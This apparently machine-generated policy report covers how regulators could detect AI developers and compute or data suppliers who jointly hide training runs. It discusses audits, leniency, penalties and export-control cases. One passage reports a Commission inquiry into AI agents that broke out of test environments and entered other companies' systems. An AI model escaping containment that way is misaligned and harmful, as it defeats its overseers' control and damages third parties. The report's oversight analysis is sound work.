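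Shen and colleagues raise further objections. A model can memorise a text without ever reproducing it, so a failure to extract the text doesn't show that the developer didn't use it. Sources also overlap, so a model may have learned an article from a copy on another website. Models can also produce a passage word for word when it wasn't in their training data. A membership test is therefore more useful for helping an official decide where to look than for settling a case, particularly when the question is who supplied the data.

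### Planting markers

Before selling a dataset, its owner can mark each buyer's copy by inserting a few random strings of words or numbers that appear in no other copy. If a model later predicts one of these markers unusually well, an official can tell which copy the developer trained on.

Markers also solve the problem of finding a control set. The owner generates 1,000 strings in the same way, plants one at random in the collection and keeps the other 999 as controls. If the developer didn't train on the collection, the planted string has only a one in 1,000 chance of getting the model's best score. Fame and date can't skew the comparison, because only the random choice distinguishes the planted string from the rest.

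A developer might remove the marker by accident while cleaning its data, since a random string looks like junk text. The model may also see the marker too few times to learn it, and rewriting the text will usually destroy it. A vendor helping the developer could give it the list of markers, so markers work best when an author or publisher plants them before the vendor receives the collection.

A developer that sells access to its model can watermark the model's output with a statistical pattern that readers don't notice. Shen and colleagues suggest using this to check whether competitors have trained on that output. The developer that added the watermark would hold the evidence, and it has no interest in helping a competitor hide the data.

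### Proving what went into a model

Membership tests and markers can find only data that somebody suspects was used. In 2023, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a more ambitious approach, called a proof of training data, in which the developer proves what it trained on.

This method applies the re-running described earlier to the training run. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals, and a verifier repeats a randomly chosen stretch of training with the declared data and checks whether the result matches the next saved copy. If the developer also trained on an undeclared dataset during that stretch, the two would probably differ. Only this method directly tests whether the list of declared data is complete, because the verifier doesn't need to know what the hidden dataset was.

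The re-runs need the same secure computers as the checks on declared workloads. The verifier also has to confirm that the first saved copy of the model was untrained, since a developer could otherwise start from a model that had already learned from the hidden data. One way to do this is to require the developer to generate the model's random starting values with a formula that the verifier can repeat.

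Even a perfect proof would show which files the developer used, but not where they came from. If a vendor had paraphrased a stolen archive before delivering it, the developer could list the paraphrased files truthfully and pass every re-run. The official would still need the vendor's records to trace the files to the archive. The method also gives the verifier the most complete access to the developer's data, so a regulator would have trouble justifying it as a routine check.

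### Comparing tokens with computing time

An easier check uses figures the regulator may already have. Suppose a developer declares that its model has 300 billion parameters and was trained on 10 trillion tokens. The token formula (6 × parameters × tokens) gives 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The suppliers' chip-hours, at 50% utilisation, imply 6 × 10^25 FLOP. The residual is 4.2 × 10^25 FLOP, enough for the same model to process another 23 trillion tokens.

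The developer might have trained on undeclared data, but there are several innocent explanations. It may have used the same text more than once, or run the chips less efficiently than the official assumed. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas note that companies can partly substitute compute for data by generating synthetic text. The developer's logs might reduce the residual as follows:

| Step | FLOP |
|---|---|
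| Suppliers' chip-hours at 50% utilisation | 6.0 × 10^25 |
| Correction because the logs show 40% | −1.2 × 10^25 |
| Training once on the declared 10 trillion tokens | −1.8 × 10^25 |
| Training a second time on half of them | −0.9 × 10^25 |
| Generating 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text with a model of the same size | −0.6 × 10^25 |
| Unexplained | 1.5 × 10^25 |

The remainder would cover about 8.3 trillion tokens, nearly as many as the developer declared. But it may only reflect the table's assumption that the chips also achieved 40% when generating text. They usually achieve much less. If they achieved about 11%, generating the text would have taken enough extra chip-hours to explain the whole remainder. The official should therefore ask how many chip-hours each activity took before accusing anyone of hiding data.

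The comparison can also expose hidden compute. If the chips on the suppliers' invoices could have performed only 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP at full speed, they could not have trained this model on 10 trillion tokens. The official would first have to rule out a mistake about the chips' number format or, for a mixture-of-experts model, the parameter count. If there was no mistake, either the developer overstated its data or model size, or it used chips that no supplier reported.

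The EU's public summaries are too imprecise for this check. The template's middle option for the amount of text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. If a developer chose that option for a model with 300 billion parameters, training could have taken between 1.8 × 10^21 and 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, a range that includes the EU's threshold. The Commission would have to request the exact numbers of unique and repeated tokens.

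The comparison will miss purchases of small datasets, however exact the figures are. Training this model on a billion tokens of expert-written answers would take 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP, or 0.01% of the declared run. Such data can affect a model out of proportion to its size, especially if it includes the questions from a safety test. It can also be expensive. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas put the annual revenue of Mercor, a company that pays experts to write training data to order, at about $450 million. An official looking for this kind of data should therefore start with the developer's payments to vendors rather than its chip-hours.

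## Turning a mismatch into proof

A large residual, such as the 1.2 million chip-hours left unexplained in the worked example, gives an official a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show that anyone lied. To prove joint concealment, the official has to establish that the reported figure was false, that both companies knew it, and that the supplier did something to help. The official can use chip and electricity records to settle whether the figure was false. Proving the rest usually depends on what people at the two companies wrote and said.

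### From a residual to a case

The official should first order the developer and all its suppliers, on the same day, to preserve their usage logs, invoices, credit notes and contract amendments, along with drafts of the notification and the messages of the people who wrote it. The order should cover more clusters and months than the official suspects, so that it doesn't reveal which hours are missing.

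Next, the official questions each company separately, because two companies that have agreed on a false total may not have agreed on the details behind it. In the worked example, most of the suspicion falls on Provider B's customer with the different name. The official could ask both companies which cluster that customer used, who had accounts on it, when its jobs started and who approved the last invoice. Honest people forget things, so a contradiction about last month is stronger evidence than one about an invoice from three years ago.

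The official then compares the answers with documents from the other side of each payment. Suppose Provider B reports 1.1 million chip-hours, but its bank received $8.4 million from the customer. At $3 per chip-hour, that would pay for 2.8 million. The companies might reply that the price was $7.50, or that the customer reserved chips it never used. The official should be able to check either claim against the contract and the usage logs.

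The official inspects the data centre after this, once they know which machines and logs to look for. Interviews work best last, because an interviewer who has read the documents can recognise a false answer. It makes sense to start with the engineers who ran the jobs, since they know what the chips did and probably had no part in reporting it, and to finish with whoever signed the notification. Employees should be able to bring their own lawyer, because the company's lawyer represents the company.

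If the official can prove the false figure but not the supplier's knowledge, there is still a case against the developer for misreporting.

### What the European Commission can demand

The Commission has been able to take some of these steps since 2 August 2026. When it requests information under Article 91, it must state the purpose, set a deadline and warn of the fines for a misleading answer. A developer's lawyers may reply for it, but the developer remains responsible if the reply is wrong, according to the Commission's text of the article. A false answer is a simpler charge than joint concealment, because the Commission can fine the developer without proving that a supplier agreed to the answer.

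The Commission can also evaluate the model itself. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026) says the Commission may demand source code, model weights and access to the infrastructure that hosts the model. This access can include, but isn't limited to, everything the developer's own employees can see. From the weights, the Commission could learn the number of parameters, which is one of the two inputs to the token formula, but not how many tokens the model processed. The machines that host a model today also may not be the ones that trained it.

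Inspections are the largest gap. A recent amendment, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a*, lets the AI Office enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff, seal rooms and order a company to keep its documents. These powers apply to certain AI systems, not to models as such. According to Mondaq, those systems include products that a developer builds on its own model. The AI Office could therefore inspect a company over its chatbot. Officials may use what they find only for "the purpose of this Regulation", which also contains the rules on models. The Commission could argue that this lets it use compute records from such an inspection against the model's developer, though the developer would probably challenge that in court. Officials couldn't use these powers to enter a data centre outside the EU, such as one in Texas.

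Two details of the implementing regulation help against joint concealment. A developer can't see the Commission's file until it receives preliminary findings, so it can't use the file to match its early answers to its supplier's. The Commission can also reopen a case it closed because of incorrect or misleading information, so it could return to two matching sets of records it had accepted if a supplier later confessed.

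The time limits are also fairly long. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine, and each information request restarts that period, up to a maximum of ten years. If a developer gave false information in September 2026 and the Commission asked about it in 2030, a fine would be possible until 2035. A supplier that kept its logs for only five years could have lawfully deleted them by then. Keeping European records for ten years would be safer.

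### The first requests and the replies

Mätzler reports that the AI Office titled its requests of 24 August "Simple request for information". The title is confusing because a company that receives a "simple request" about an AI system doesn't have to answer, whereas Article 91 says that the developer of a model "shall supply" the information. According to Euractiv, a developer that doesn't answer can be fined only after a second request.

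Besides its copyright questions, the AI Office asked developers of the most advanced models about safety, including how they protect models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor models after release. None of the reported questions was about training compute.

DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reports that all the companies that received the safety questions had answered by 9 November, and that the AI Office was still analysing the replies. On 6 November, the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which their AI agents broke out of test environments and entered other companies' systems. It asked how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models were involved and what the companies had changed.

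Developers have to report such incidents themselves. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had filed reports but the Commission had sometimes learned of cases from the press. She added that the first step is always a request for information and that investigations can follow, which suggests that no formal investigation had begun. If the Commission sometimes relies on the press to learn about attacks on other companies, it is unlikely to hear about a false compute figure, which has no obvious victim to complain.

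A dispute over the incidents could also affect compute cases. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act doesn't cover models still in testing, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. A Commission official replied that the Act applies once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. A developer that had trained a very large model but not yet released it could make the same argument as the lawyers.

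Campaigners have noticed that the Commission depends on what developers declare. In an open letter described in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), they ask the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims, including those about compute use. They also want the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal of models from the market.

### How Cadence hid a customer's name

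The examples of concealment that investigators have proved come from export controls. The two cases below concern what companies or individuals shipped and to whom, and neither involves a false report about training.

In July 2025, Cadence Design Systems, a Californian company that sells chip design tools, agreed to plead guilty to illegally exporting them to a restricted Chinese military university, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million*. The charge was conspiracy, according to the department's *Plea Agreement* (2025).

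Cadence hid who the customer was. Prosecutors said it sold to the National University of Defense Technology through a Chinese front company, knowing that exports to the university were restricted, Local News Matters reported. Employees wrote the university's name only in Chinese and removed references to the military, according to GRC Report's *Cadence to Pay Over $140 Million & Plead Guilty*. Cadence and its Chinese business made at least 59 such exports. The exports ended in September 2020, when Cadence dropped the front company, CSCC, because of its link to the university, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Cadence Design Systems, Inc* (2025).

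It isn't clear why investigators first looked at Cadence. But the way its employees wrote about the customer is strong evidence of intent, because a company has little ordinary reason to use a customer's name in one language and avoid it in another. An investigator looking for hidden compute should search messages for project nicknames and for names in every language the staff use, and check when a name disappeared from the records.

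Bacic (2025), in *American Leader in Semiconductor Design Agrees To Pay $140M*, puts the sales at $45.3 million. Cadence agreed to pay $140.6 million in total, about three times as much. GRC Report says its penalty was reduced by only 20% because it didn't cooperate fully. The settlement came almost five years after the last export, so a supplier that deleted its records after five years would soon have lost the relevant ones.

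### The dummy servers

A more recent case involves the chips that train AI models. On 8 October 2026, Ting-Wei Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods and defraud the United States, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Sun, a broker, had worked as a contractor for Super Micro, a Californian server maker.

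A company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say people working with it repacked servers in unmarked boxes to hide their destination and sent them to China. The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case* reports that at least $510 million worth allegedly went there in a few weeks of spring 2025.

The servers had left for China by the time a US Commerce Department officer came to inspect them in December 2025, according to the indictment. Sun and another broker allegedly filled a warehouse with thousands of dummy servers and used a hair dryer to move labels and serial numbers onto them. Surveillance cameras recorded the work. It isn't clear how investigators first learned of the scheme, but prosecutors have footage that doesn't depend on either trading partner's paperwork as evidence.

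Only Sun has been convicted. Prosecutors have also charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, and Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office. Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*), and Chang is a fugitive. Super Micro is not a defendant. A judge will sentence Sun in September 2027, according to UA.News' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case*. The export count carried up to 20 years in prison when prosecutors announced the charges.

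Serial numbers are weak evidence when the people under inspection can move them. An inspector should switch on some servers chosen at random and have each chip in them sign a message with its secret key. Even if only a tenth of the servers were fake, testing 30 would find at least one fake about 96% of the time.

The defendants also allegedly tried to deceive Super Micro's auditors, and the company said in August that an independent review had found its current senior management didn't know about the scheme. If that is right, the "supplier" in a case of joint concealment could be a few salespeople hiding the deal from their employer as well as the regulator. The company's auditors would then be useful witnesses, and an official who treated the whole company as a suspect might lose their help.

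### The race to report

Investigators can also give the two companies a reason to turn on each other. In the earlier example, concealment is worth $400 million to the developer, which pays the supplier $100 million for its help. The fines are $800 million for the developer and $200 million for the supplier. Suppose this time the regulator also takes back whatever each company gained.

A mismatch has a one-in-three chance of leading to an investigation. If both companies stay silent, the investigation succeeds 60% of the time, so the chance of being caught is 20% at the start. The developer expects to make $60 million and the supplier $40 million, and both agree to the plan.

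Now a mismatch appears and the regulator opens an investigation. It offers leniency to the first company to report, which pays no fine but still gives up its gain. If both report at the same time, each has an even chance of being treated as first. The table shows what each company expects to end up with, in millions of dollars.

| | Supplier stays silent | Supplier reports |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer stays silent** | Developer −420, supplier −80 | Developer −900, supplier 0 |
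| **Developer reports** | Developer −100, supplier −200 | Developer −500, supplier −100 |

Each company loses less by reporting, whatever the other does. If the supplier stays silent, the developer loses $100 million by reporting and $420 million by staying silent. If the supplier reports, the developer loses $500 million by reporting too and $900 million by staying silent. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both report even though each would lose less if both stayed silent.

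Leniency would have achieved nothing before the mismatch, when the supplier expected $40 million from silence and zero from reporting. With these numbers, reporting becomes the better choice for both companies once the chance of being caught exceeds one in three. A residual can therefore help the regulator even if it is much too weak to prove anything, because it makes each company worry about what the other will do. The regulator should announce its leniency offer when it sends the preservation orders, and tell both companies that only the first to report will benefit.

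Financial ties weaken the race to report first. If the supplier owned more than about 17% of the developer, its share of the developer's extra losses would outweigh what it saved by reporting first. The developer would still want to report in this example, but the regulator would lose one of its two possible witnesses. A supplier may also stay silent because it hopes for another ten years of business from the developer, which the table doesn't account for.

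### When leniency makes concealment cheaper

Companies that expect a race also expect to escape half of the fines on average. This can make them more willing to start.

In the example without leniency, the two companies expected to gain $100 million together. If they know that any investigation will end in a race, they will expect every investigation to succeed, but they will expect to pay only half the fines on average. Their expected gain falls to $67 million, so leniency helps but doesn't stop them.

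The result is different if the regulator would win 90% of its investigations without a confession. The companies would then expect to lose a combined $50 million, so they wouldn't start colluding. If the regulator offered leniency anyway, they would expect to gain $67 million. With these numbers, leniency is worth offering only if the regulator would otherwise win fewer than two-thirds of its investigations.

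A regulator should therefore withdraw the offer once it has enough evidence. Under the US Justice Department's leniency programme for cartels, a company that comes forward after an investigation has begun can't qualify if the department already has evidence likely to convict it. The regulator also has to make the company give up its gain. Otherwise a developer could hide a training run, release its model early, then confess and keep the profits.

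### Evidence from cartels

Nathan Miller's *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (2009) tests whether leniency works in practice. Miller used 20 years of US Justice Department charges against cartels, from a period that includes a major expansion of the department's leniency programme in 1993. Cartel discoveries rose around the time of the expansion and later fell below their earlier level. Miller's model predicts this pattern if leniency first exposes existing cartels and then deters new ones. But nobody can count the cartels that stay hidden, so some of the later fall could have happened because the remaining cartels became more careful.

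A laboratory experiment avoids this problem because the researchers can see every agreement. In *Fines, Leniency, and Rewards in Antitrust* (2012), Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues had pairs of participants set prices repeatedly and let them form cartels and report them. Leniency led to fewer cartels but made the surviving ones more stable. When participants could also earn a reward for reporting, prices fell to the competitive level.

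Each agreement in the experiment had only two members, so it resembles a developer and a single supplier more closely than most cartel cases do. But the participants played for small sums and had no shares in each other or contracts worth billions. The experiment is decent evidence that a reward can do more than immunity alone, but weak evidence about how large the reward for a cloud company would have to be.

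In the payoff example, a reward of just over $40 million, about 5% of the developer's fine, would persuade the supplier to report before any investigation began. But a supplier could then join the scheme in order to report it and collect the reward. It seems safer to pay rewards to employees who had no part in the decision, and to offer the companies only leniency.

### Who protects the employees

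An employee who reports can break an agreement that both companies would have kept. Employee reporting also works when a developer owns its chips and has no outside supplier to race against. In the leak formula, raising each insider's chance of talking from 0.5% to 2% raises the chance of a leak among 20 people from 10% to 33%.

California's SB 53 forbids developers of frontier models to retaliate against certain employees who report a violation of the law or a serious danger to the public. It covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. That probably excludes an accountant who notices a strange invoice from a cloud company, and certainly excludes a technician at the cloud company. They would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees of any company who report what they reasonably believe is a breach of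 the law. This is another reason to give suppliers their own reporting duty, because without one a technician might have trouble saying which law the supplier had broken.

European law is more useful for suppliers' staff. Article 87 of the AI Act applies the EU's whistleblower directive to reports of breaches of the Act. The directive protects people who learn of a breach through their work, including those who work for a company's contractors and suppliers. They can report through the AI Office's whistleblower tool. But much of the relevant work happens in the United States, and the directive may do little for an American engineer fired by an American employer.

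Neither SB 53 nor the AI Act offers whistleblowers a reward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission does, at 10% to 30% of what it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. An employee could use that programme if a developer also gave investors a false figure for its compute. Reporting a false figure given only to a safety regulator would earn the employee nothing.

### False reports and trade secrets

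Rewards attract people who are mistaken or want to hurt an employer, and a rival could use an anonymous channel to send officials after a competitor. An official should therefore treat a report as a reason to check records, never as proof. Useful reports contain details the official can test, such as a cluster's name, the dates of a run or an invoice number. If someone says that a developer used a certain cluster in March, and the residual also comes from that cluster in March, the two pieces of evidence support each other, but only if the official hasn't made the residual public.

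The regulator should punish people who knowingly make false reports, but not those whose honest reports turn out to be wrong. Few technicians can see both the usage logs and the notification, so even a careful one will sometimes misunderstand what happened.

An employee who copies a company's logs also risks a lawsuit over trade secrets. American law gives immunity to someone who confidentially shows a trade secret to a federal, state or local official solely to report a suspected violation. It doesn't mention foreign officials, so an employee who sent the same file to the AI Office would take a greater risk. The employee can reduce that risk by sending only chip-hours, dates and customer names, which are enough to start an inquiry. Officials can then demand the rest from the company.

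Companies similarly worry about what happens to their documents in a case against someone else. Under the Commission's implementing regulation, the accused developer's outside lawyers and experts can normally read the whole file, but the developer's own staff receive only versions with business secrets removed. A cloud company that voluntarily hands over its invoices has to accept these terms. It can be fairly confident that its prices won't reach rivals, but the developer will probably work out who supplied the invoices. An employee named in them is in a worse position, so officials should remove names they don't need before the documents enter the file.

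## Setting audits and penalties

Proving one case of concealment deters other pairs of companies only if they expect to lose more than they gain. Under the collusion condition, they expect to profit from concealment as long as G − c − p(F1 + F2) is positive. Lawmakers set the fines, F1 and F2, while the chance of detection, p, depends a good deal on audits and on whether the auditors report what they find.

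### What today's fines can deter

The EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum is $1.5 billion. Suppose concealment costs nothing and the supplier faces no fine. If the companies gain $300 million from it, the Commission has to detect more than 20% of cases to deter them. If they gain $5 billion, no detection rate would deter them, because they would still be $3.5 billion ahead after paying the fine.

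The fine goes further if the regulator also takes back the gain.

| Joint gain | Detection needed if the companies keep the gain | Detection needed if the regulator takes it back |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 7% | 6% |
| $300 million | 20% | 17% |
| $1 billion | 67% | 40% |
| $5 billion | Impossible | 77% |

A gain of $5 billion is about five weeks of this developer's total sales. Skipping a notification seems unlikely to be worth that much, but avoiding a rule that held back a major release might be.

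These figures also assume the maximum fine. If the Commission usually imposed a third of it, the chance of detection would have to be 60% to offset the $300 million gain. The maximum depends on turnover in the previous financial year, so a developer whose sales triple every year risks a fine of only about 1% of its current sales.

American fines are far smaller. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), California's SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million. New York and Illinois allow up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A developer with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in $1 million about every ten minutes. Even if an Illinois court counted 20 missed duties as separate violations, the total would be at most $58 million, which is too little to deter a $300 million gain even if detection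 were certain.

The state laws also demand less, so developers gain less by avoiding them. But the annual audit that Illinois will require could easily cost more than the $1 million penalty a developer risks the first time it skips one. A false compute figure may not be an offence in itself, because the ban on false statements in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers catastrophic risk and the developer's safety framework but doesn't mention training compute.

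### Penalties other than fines

The same developer earns about $137 million a day, so an 11-day suspension of its business would cost it as much as the EU's maximum fine. To deter a violation that would gain $5 billion and has a 50% chance of being detected, the regulator would need penalties worth $10 billion, or the maximum fine plus about two months' suspension. A suspension that long would cut off millions of customers who had done nothing wrong, so the regulator would probably never impose it, and the companies could reasonably ignore the threat.

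**Loss of chip supply.** A regulator could order suppliers not to provide the developer with chips or computing power for training new models, while letting it serve customers with its old ones. Heim and colleagues suggest that compute providers could enforce rules by restricting access for customers who break them, much as airlines have to refuse boarding to some passengers. A provider that helped hide the training run is a poor choice to enforce the order, so the order should go to all the developer's suppliers, including chip sellers. A developer with its own data centre would keep its existing chips, and inspectors would have to check that it wasn't training on them.

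**Loss of permission.** *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes that developers should need a regulator's authorisation before training any model above a large compute threshold, and a second approval before releasing it. The proposal draws on how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. Refusing permission would hurt a developer more than most fines, but requiring it would also give developers more to gain from concealment. If approval took three months and the model would bring in a tenth of the company's sales, hiding compute to appear below the threshold could be worth $1.25 billion. The EU's maximum fine would deter that only if the chance of detection were above 83%. A licensing law therefore needs better detection than a notification law does, and *Certified Safe* calls for urgent research on tracking compute use.

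**Delayed release.** After proving an offence, the regulator could delay the release of the developer's next model. A four-month delay to a model worth a tenth of sales would cost about $1.7 billion. This penalty suits the offence well because the offence often gains the developer an earlier release. The regulator shouldn't impose a delay on suspicion alone, because an honest developer with an unexplained residual would lose about $14 million a day while it searched for old logs.

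**Personal liability.** Suppose a manager expects a $2 million bonus from an early release and has a 20% chance of being caught. A personal fine would have to exceed $10 million to deter the manager, and the company might secretly reimburse it. It couldn't reimburse a prison sentence or a ban from running a company. The law could require one named person at the developer and another at the supplier to sign the chip-hour report, and punish them only if they knew it was false. If it also punished honest mistakes, careful people would refuse to sign.

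### Whether to fine the developer, the supplier or both

The AI Act's fines for general-purpose models apply to developers, so a cloud company that helped one hide a training run would not be fined under them. If the EU could also fine the cloud company 3% of its turnover, and that turnover was $200 billion, the maximum combined fine would rise from $1.5 billion to $7.5 billion. A chance of detection above 67% would then deter the companies from hiding a run for the $5 billion gain, and a chance above 4% would deter them from doing so for the $300 million one, which is a good reason to make both companies liable.

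Fining the supplier adds much less deterrence when the supplier is small. A data vendor with $5 million in assets can't pay more than $5 million, even if the legal fine is larger, and a developer could set up such a vendor to limit what the regulator can collect. The law should let the regulator collect the rest of the fine from the developer, and from the vendor's owners if they knew about the scheme.

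Suppliers should face a modest fine for carelessness and a large one for knowingly helping a developer hide its compute or data use. Fining them the same amount for all false reports, even unknowing ones, would be easier. But an honest supplier can't always tell when a customer has given it a false name or purpose, and it might stop renting to AI developers if every mistake could cost it 3% of its sales. Having two levels of fine would avoid most of this problem. A developer that runs its own data centre should face the supplier's fine as well as its own, or it would risk less than one that rents.

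Illinois may already be able to penalize suppliers under its Act. The Act defines a frontier developer as a person who trains a frontier model or initiates its training, and "person" includes a "group of persons acting in concert". A prosecutor could therefore argue that a developer and supplier who hid a training run together were jointly a frontier developer. No court has considered this because the Act doesn't take effect until January 2027. Even if the argument succeeded, it would achieve little because the penalties are so low.

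### Choosing whom to audit

In 2024, Heim and colleagues found that neither the American executive order nor the proposed AI Act included a practical way to carry out robust random spot checks. Without such checks, a regulator will tend to investigate whoever looks suspicious.

Suppose a regulator oversees 40 developers and can audit ten a year. If it picks the ten with the largest residuals or the most late reports, it will catch many developers who misreport alone. But companies that hide compute together have matching records, so they would rank near the bottom. If the regulator picks all ten at random, every developer has a 25% chance of an audit, but the regulator will pass over some obvious warning signs.

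A mixture is better. The regulator could choose six developers by risk and four at random from the other 34, who would each have a 12% chance of an audit in any year. If audits cover the previous five years, a false report has about a 47% chance of being audited within that period. If an audit exposes a false report 80% of the time, the overall chance of detection is 37%, which is enough for the EU's maximum fine to deter a developer from seeking the $300 million gain. If an audit exposes a false report only 30% of the time, which may be more realistic when two companies have prepared their records together, the overall chance falls to 14%. The regulator would then have to rely on leaks and confessions to make up the difference.

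If the regulator instead audited all 40 developers in a fixed order, a developer that had just finished an audit would know it had about four years to prepare for the next one. Announcing inspection dates causes a similar problem, because a data centre's operator could move a training run elsewhere for the day.

The very largest developers are few enough that the regulator can audit them all every year, and it should choose at random which clusters and months to examine. Small data vendors are far more numerous, so it makes sense to choose at random which vendors to audit, and to do so often because leaks are less likely at small vendors.

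### When companies can refuse to take part

Heavy penalties can backfire in a voluntary scheme. Let V be what a company gains from membership, such as customers' trust, C its cost of following the rules, and q the chance that the scheme wrongly penalises it by an amount F. An honest company will join only if:

V − C − qF > 0

Suppose V is $100 million, C is $20 million and F is $1.5 billion. If q is 2%, the company expects to gain $50 million by joining. If q is 6%, it expects to lose $10 million, so it stays out. A company that planned to hide a training run would face a higher chance of a penalty and have even more reason to stay out, so the scheme could lose the companies that most need monitoring.

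Cutting q, the chance that an honest member is wrongly fined, from 6% to 2% helps that member as much as cutting the fine by two-thirds, and it doesn't reduce the expected fine for concealment. A voluntary scheme should therefore spend money on better evidence and a fair appeals process before it reduces penalties.

Companies can also escape a mandatory rule by leaving the country. This is less of a problem if the rule applies to everyone who sells in a large market. If a fifth of the developer's $50 billion turnover came from Europe, leaving the European market would lose it $10 billion in turnover a year.

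### The Gujarat experiment

If a developer chooses and pays its auditor, the auditor also has a reason to help the developer hide things. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India, to test a way to prevent this (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

Since 1996, the state had made plants with high pollution potential hire an outside auditor every year. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years and could audit at most 15 plants a year. No firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, less than the required measurements usually cost, so some auditors presumably didn't take them all.

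The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a new system with four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
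4. In the second year, the fund paid 52,500 rupees per audit to the most accurate half of auditors and 35,000 to the least accurate quarter.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that a plant's pollution was below the legal limit, with many of the false readings just below it. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to make such a false report. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests that the incentives made the difference rather than the choice of auditor.

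The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a measure of how widely readings vary. The dirtiest plants cut their pollution most, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. Honest auditing therefore worked partly because the regulator could penalize plants for what the audits found.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed, though they found some evidence that paying for accuracy helped. They also warn that the results may not apply to other industries. The new system didn't make more plants submit an audit report, and about 30% still filed none. This is discouraging for compute audits, because better auditors are similarly unlikely to find a developer that never admits the law applies to it.

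AI developers could also offer an auditor much larger bribes than the plants in Gujarat, which each had less than about $2 million of invested capital. Suppose an auditor makes $5 million a year from compute audits and would lose ten years of that income if a re-check exposed a false report. Re-checking 20% of audits would make the expected loss $10 million, and a developer with $300 million to gain could easily offer a larger bribe. Even re-checking every audit would raise the loss only to $50 million. Dishonest compute auditors should therefore also face large fines and prison.

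Re-checks would also work differently, because a finished training run can't be measured again the way engineers can re-measure a chimney ten days later. A second auditor would have to repeat the calculation from saved logs and meter readings, which only helps if those records are genuine. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative, in which whoever hires an agent secretly changes something and sees whether the agent reports it. A regulator could use an ordinary-looking company to rent a known number of chip-hours from a provider, then check whether the provider's report and the auditor's total included them.

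### Who chooses and pays AI auditors

None of the new American arrangements comes close to Gujarat's reformed system.

| Scheme | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who re-checks | Access to suppliers' records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, reformed | Researchers, at random | A central fund | Engineering colleges, 20% of readings | Not relevant |
| Illinois, from 2028 | The developer | The developer | Nobody specified | No separate right |
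| California's register | Apparently the audited company | Apparently the audited company | Nobody specified | No known right |
| White House accord | The company | Not specified | Nobody outside the company | Not mentioned |

Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of large AI developers. The developer can't make the auditor's pay depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. These rules prevent the most obvious conflicts, but an auditor who wants to be rehired next year still has a reason to please the client. The rules also include nothing about suppliers, so an audit firm that earned most of its income from the developer's cloud provider could apparently qualify.

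The auditor is entitled to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, but the developer can stop the auditor from taking notes or making copies. The materials might include the developer's copy of a cloud invoice, but the Act gives the auditor no right to ask the cloud company for the original. The state receives a redacted report. The audit checks whether the developer has followed its safety framework and published the required information. Nobody has to verify the developer's compute.

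The duty also applies only to companies with a model above 10^26 FLOP and annual revenue above $500 million. A developer that hid its only such model would never have to hire an auditor. Developers with other models above the threshold would still have to hire an auditor, so the duty could at least bring an outsider into the largest companies.

In September 2026, CIO Dive reported, **California** Governor Newsom signed two bills on AI auditing. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity, and SB 813 sets out how outside organisations can verify that AI systems comply with state law. LegiList's *AB 1405* summarises an earlier version of that bill, which included a rule about auditors whom the audited company had employed in the previous 12 months. A register is useful because the state can remove dishonest auditors from it, but it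 is unlikely to be enough if companies still choose and pay their auditors. Gujarat's auditors already needed certificates when 29% of their audits were false.

DLA Piper (2026) describes a federal proposal with the same weakness. The government would license and oversee audit organisations, but developers would still hire them. Virginia has told its officials to study a similar system.

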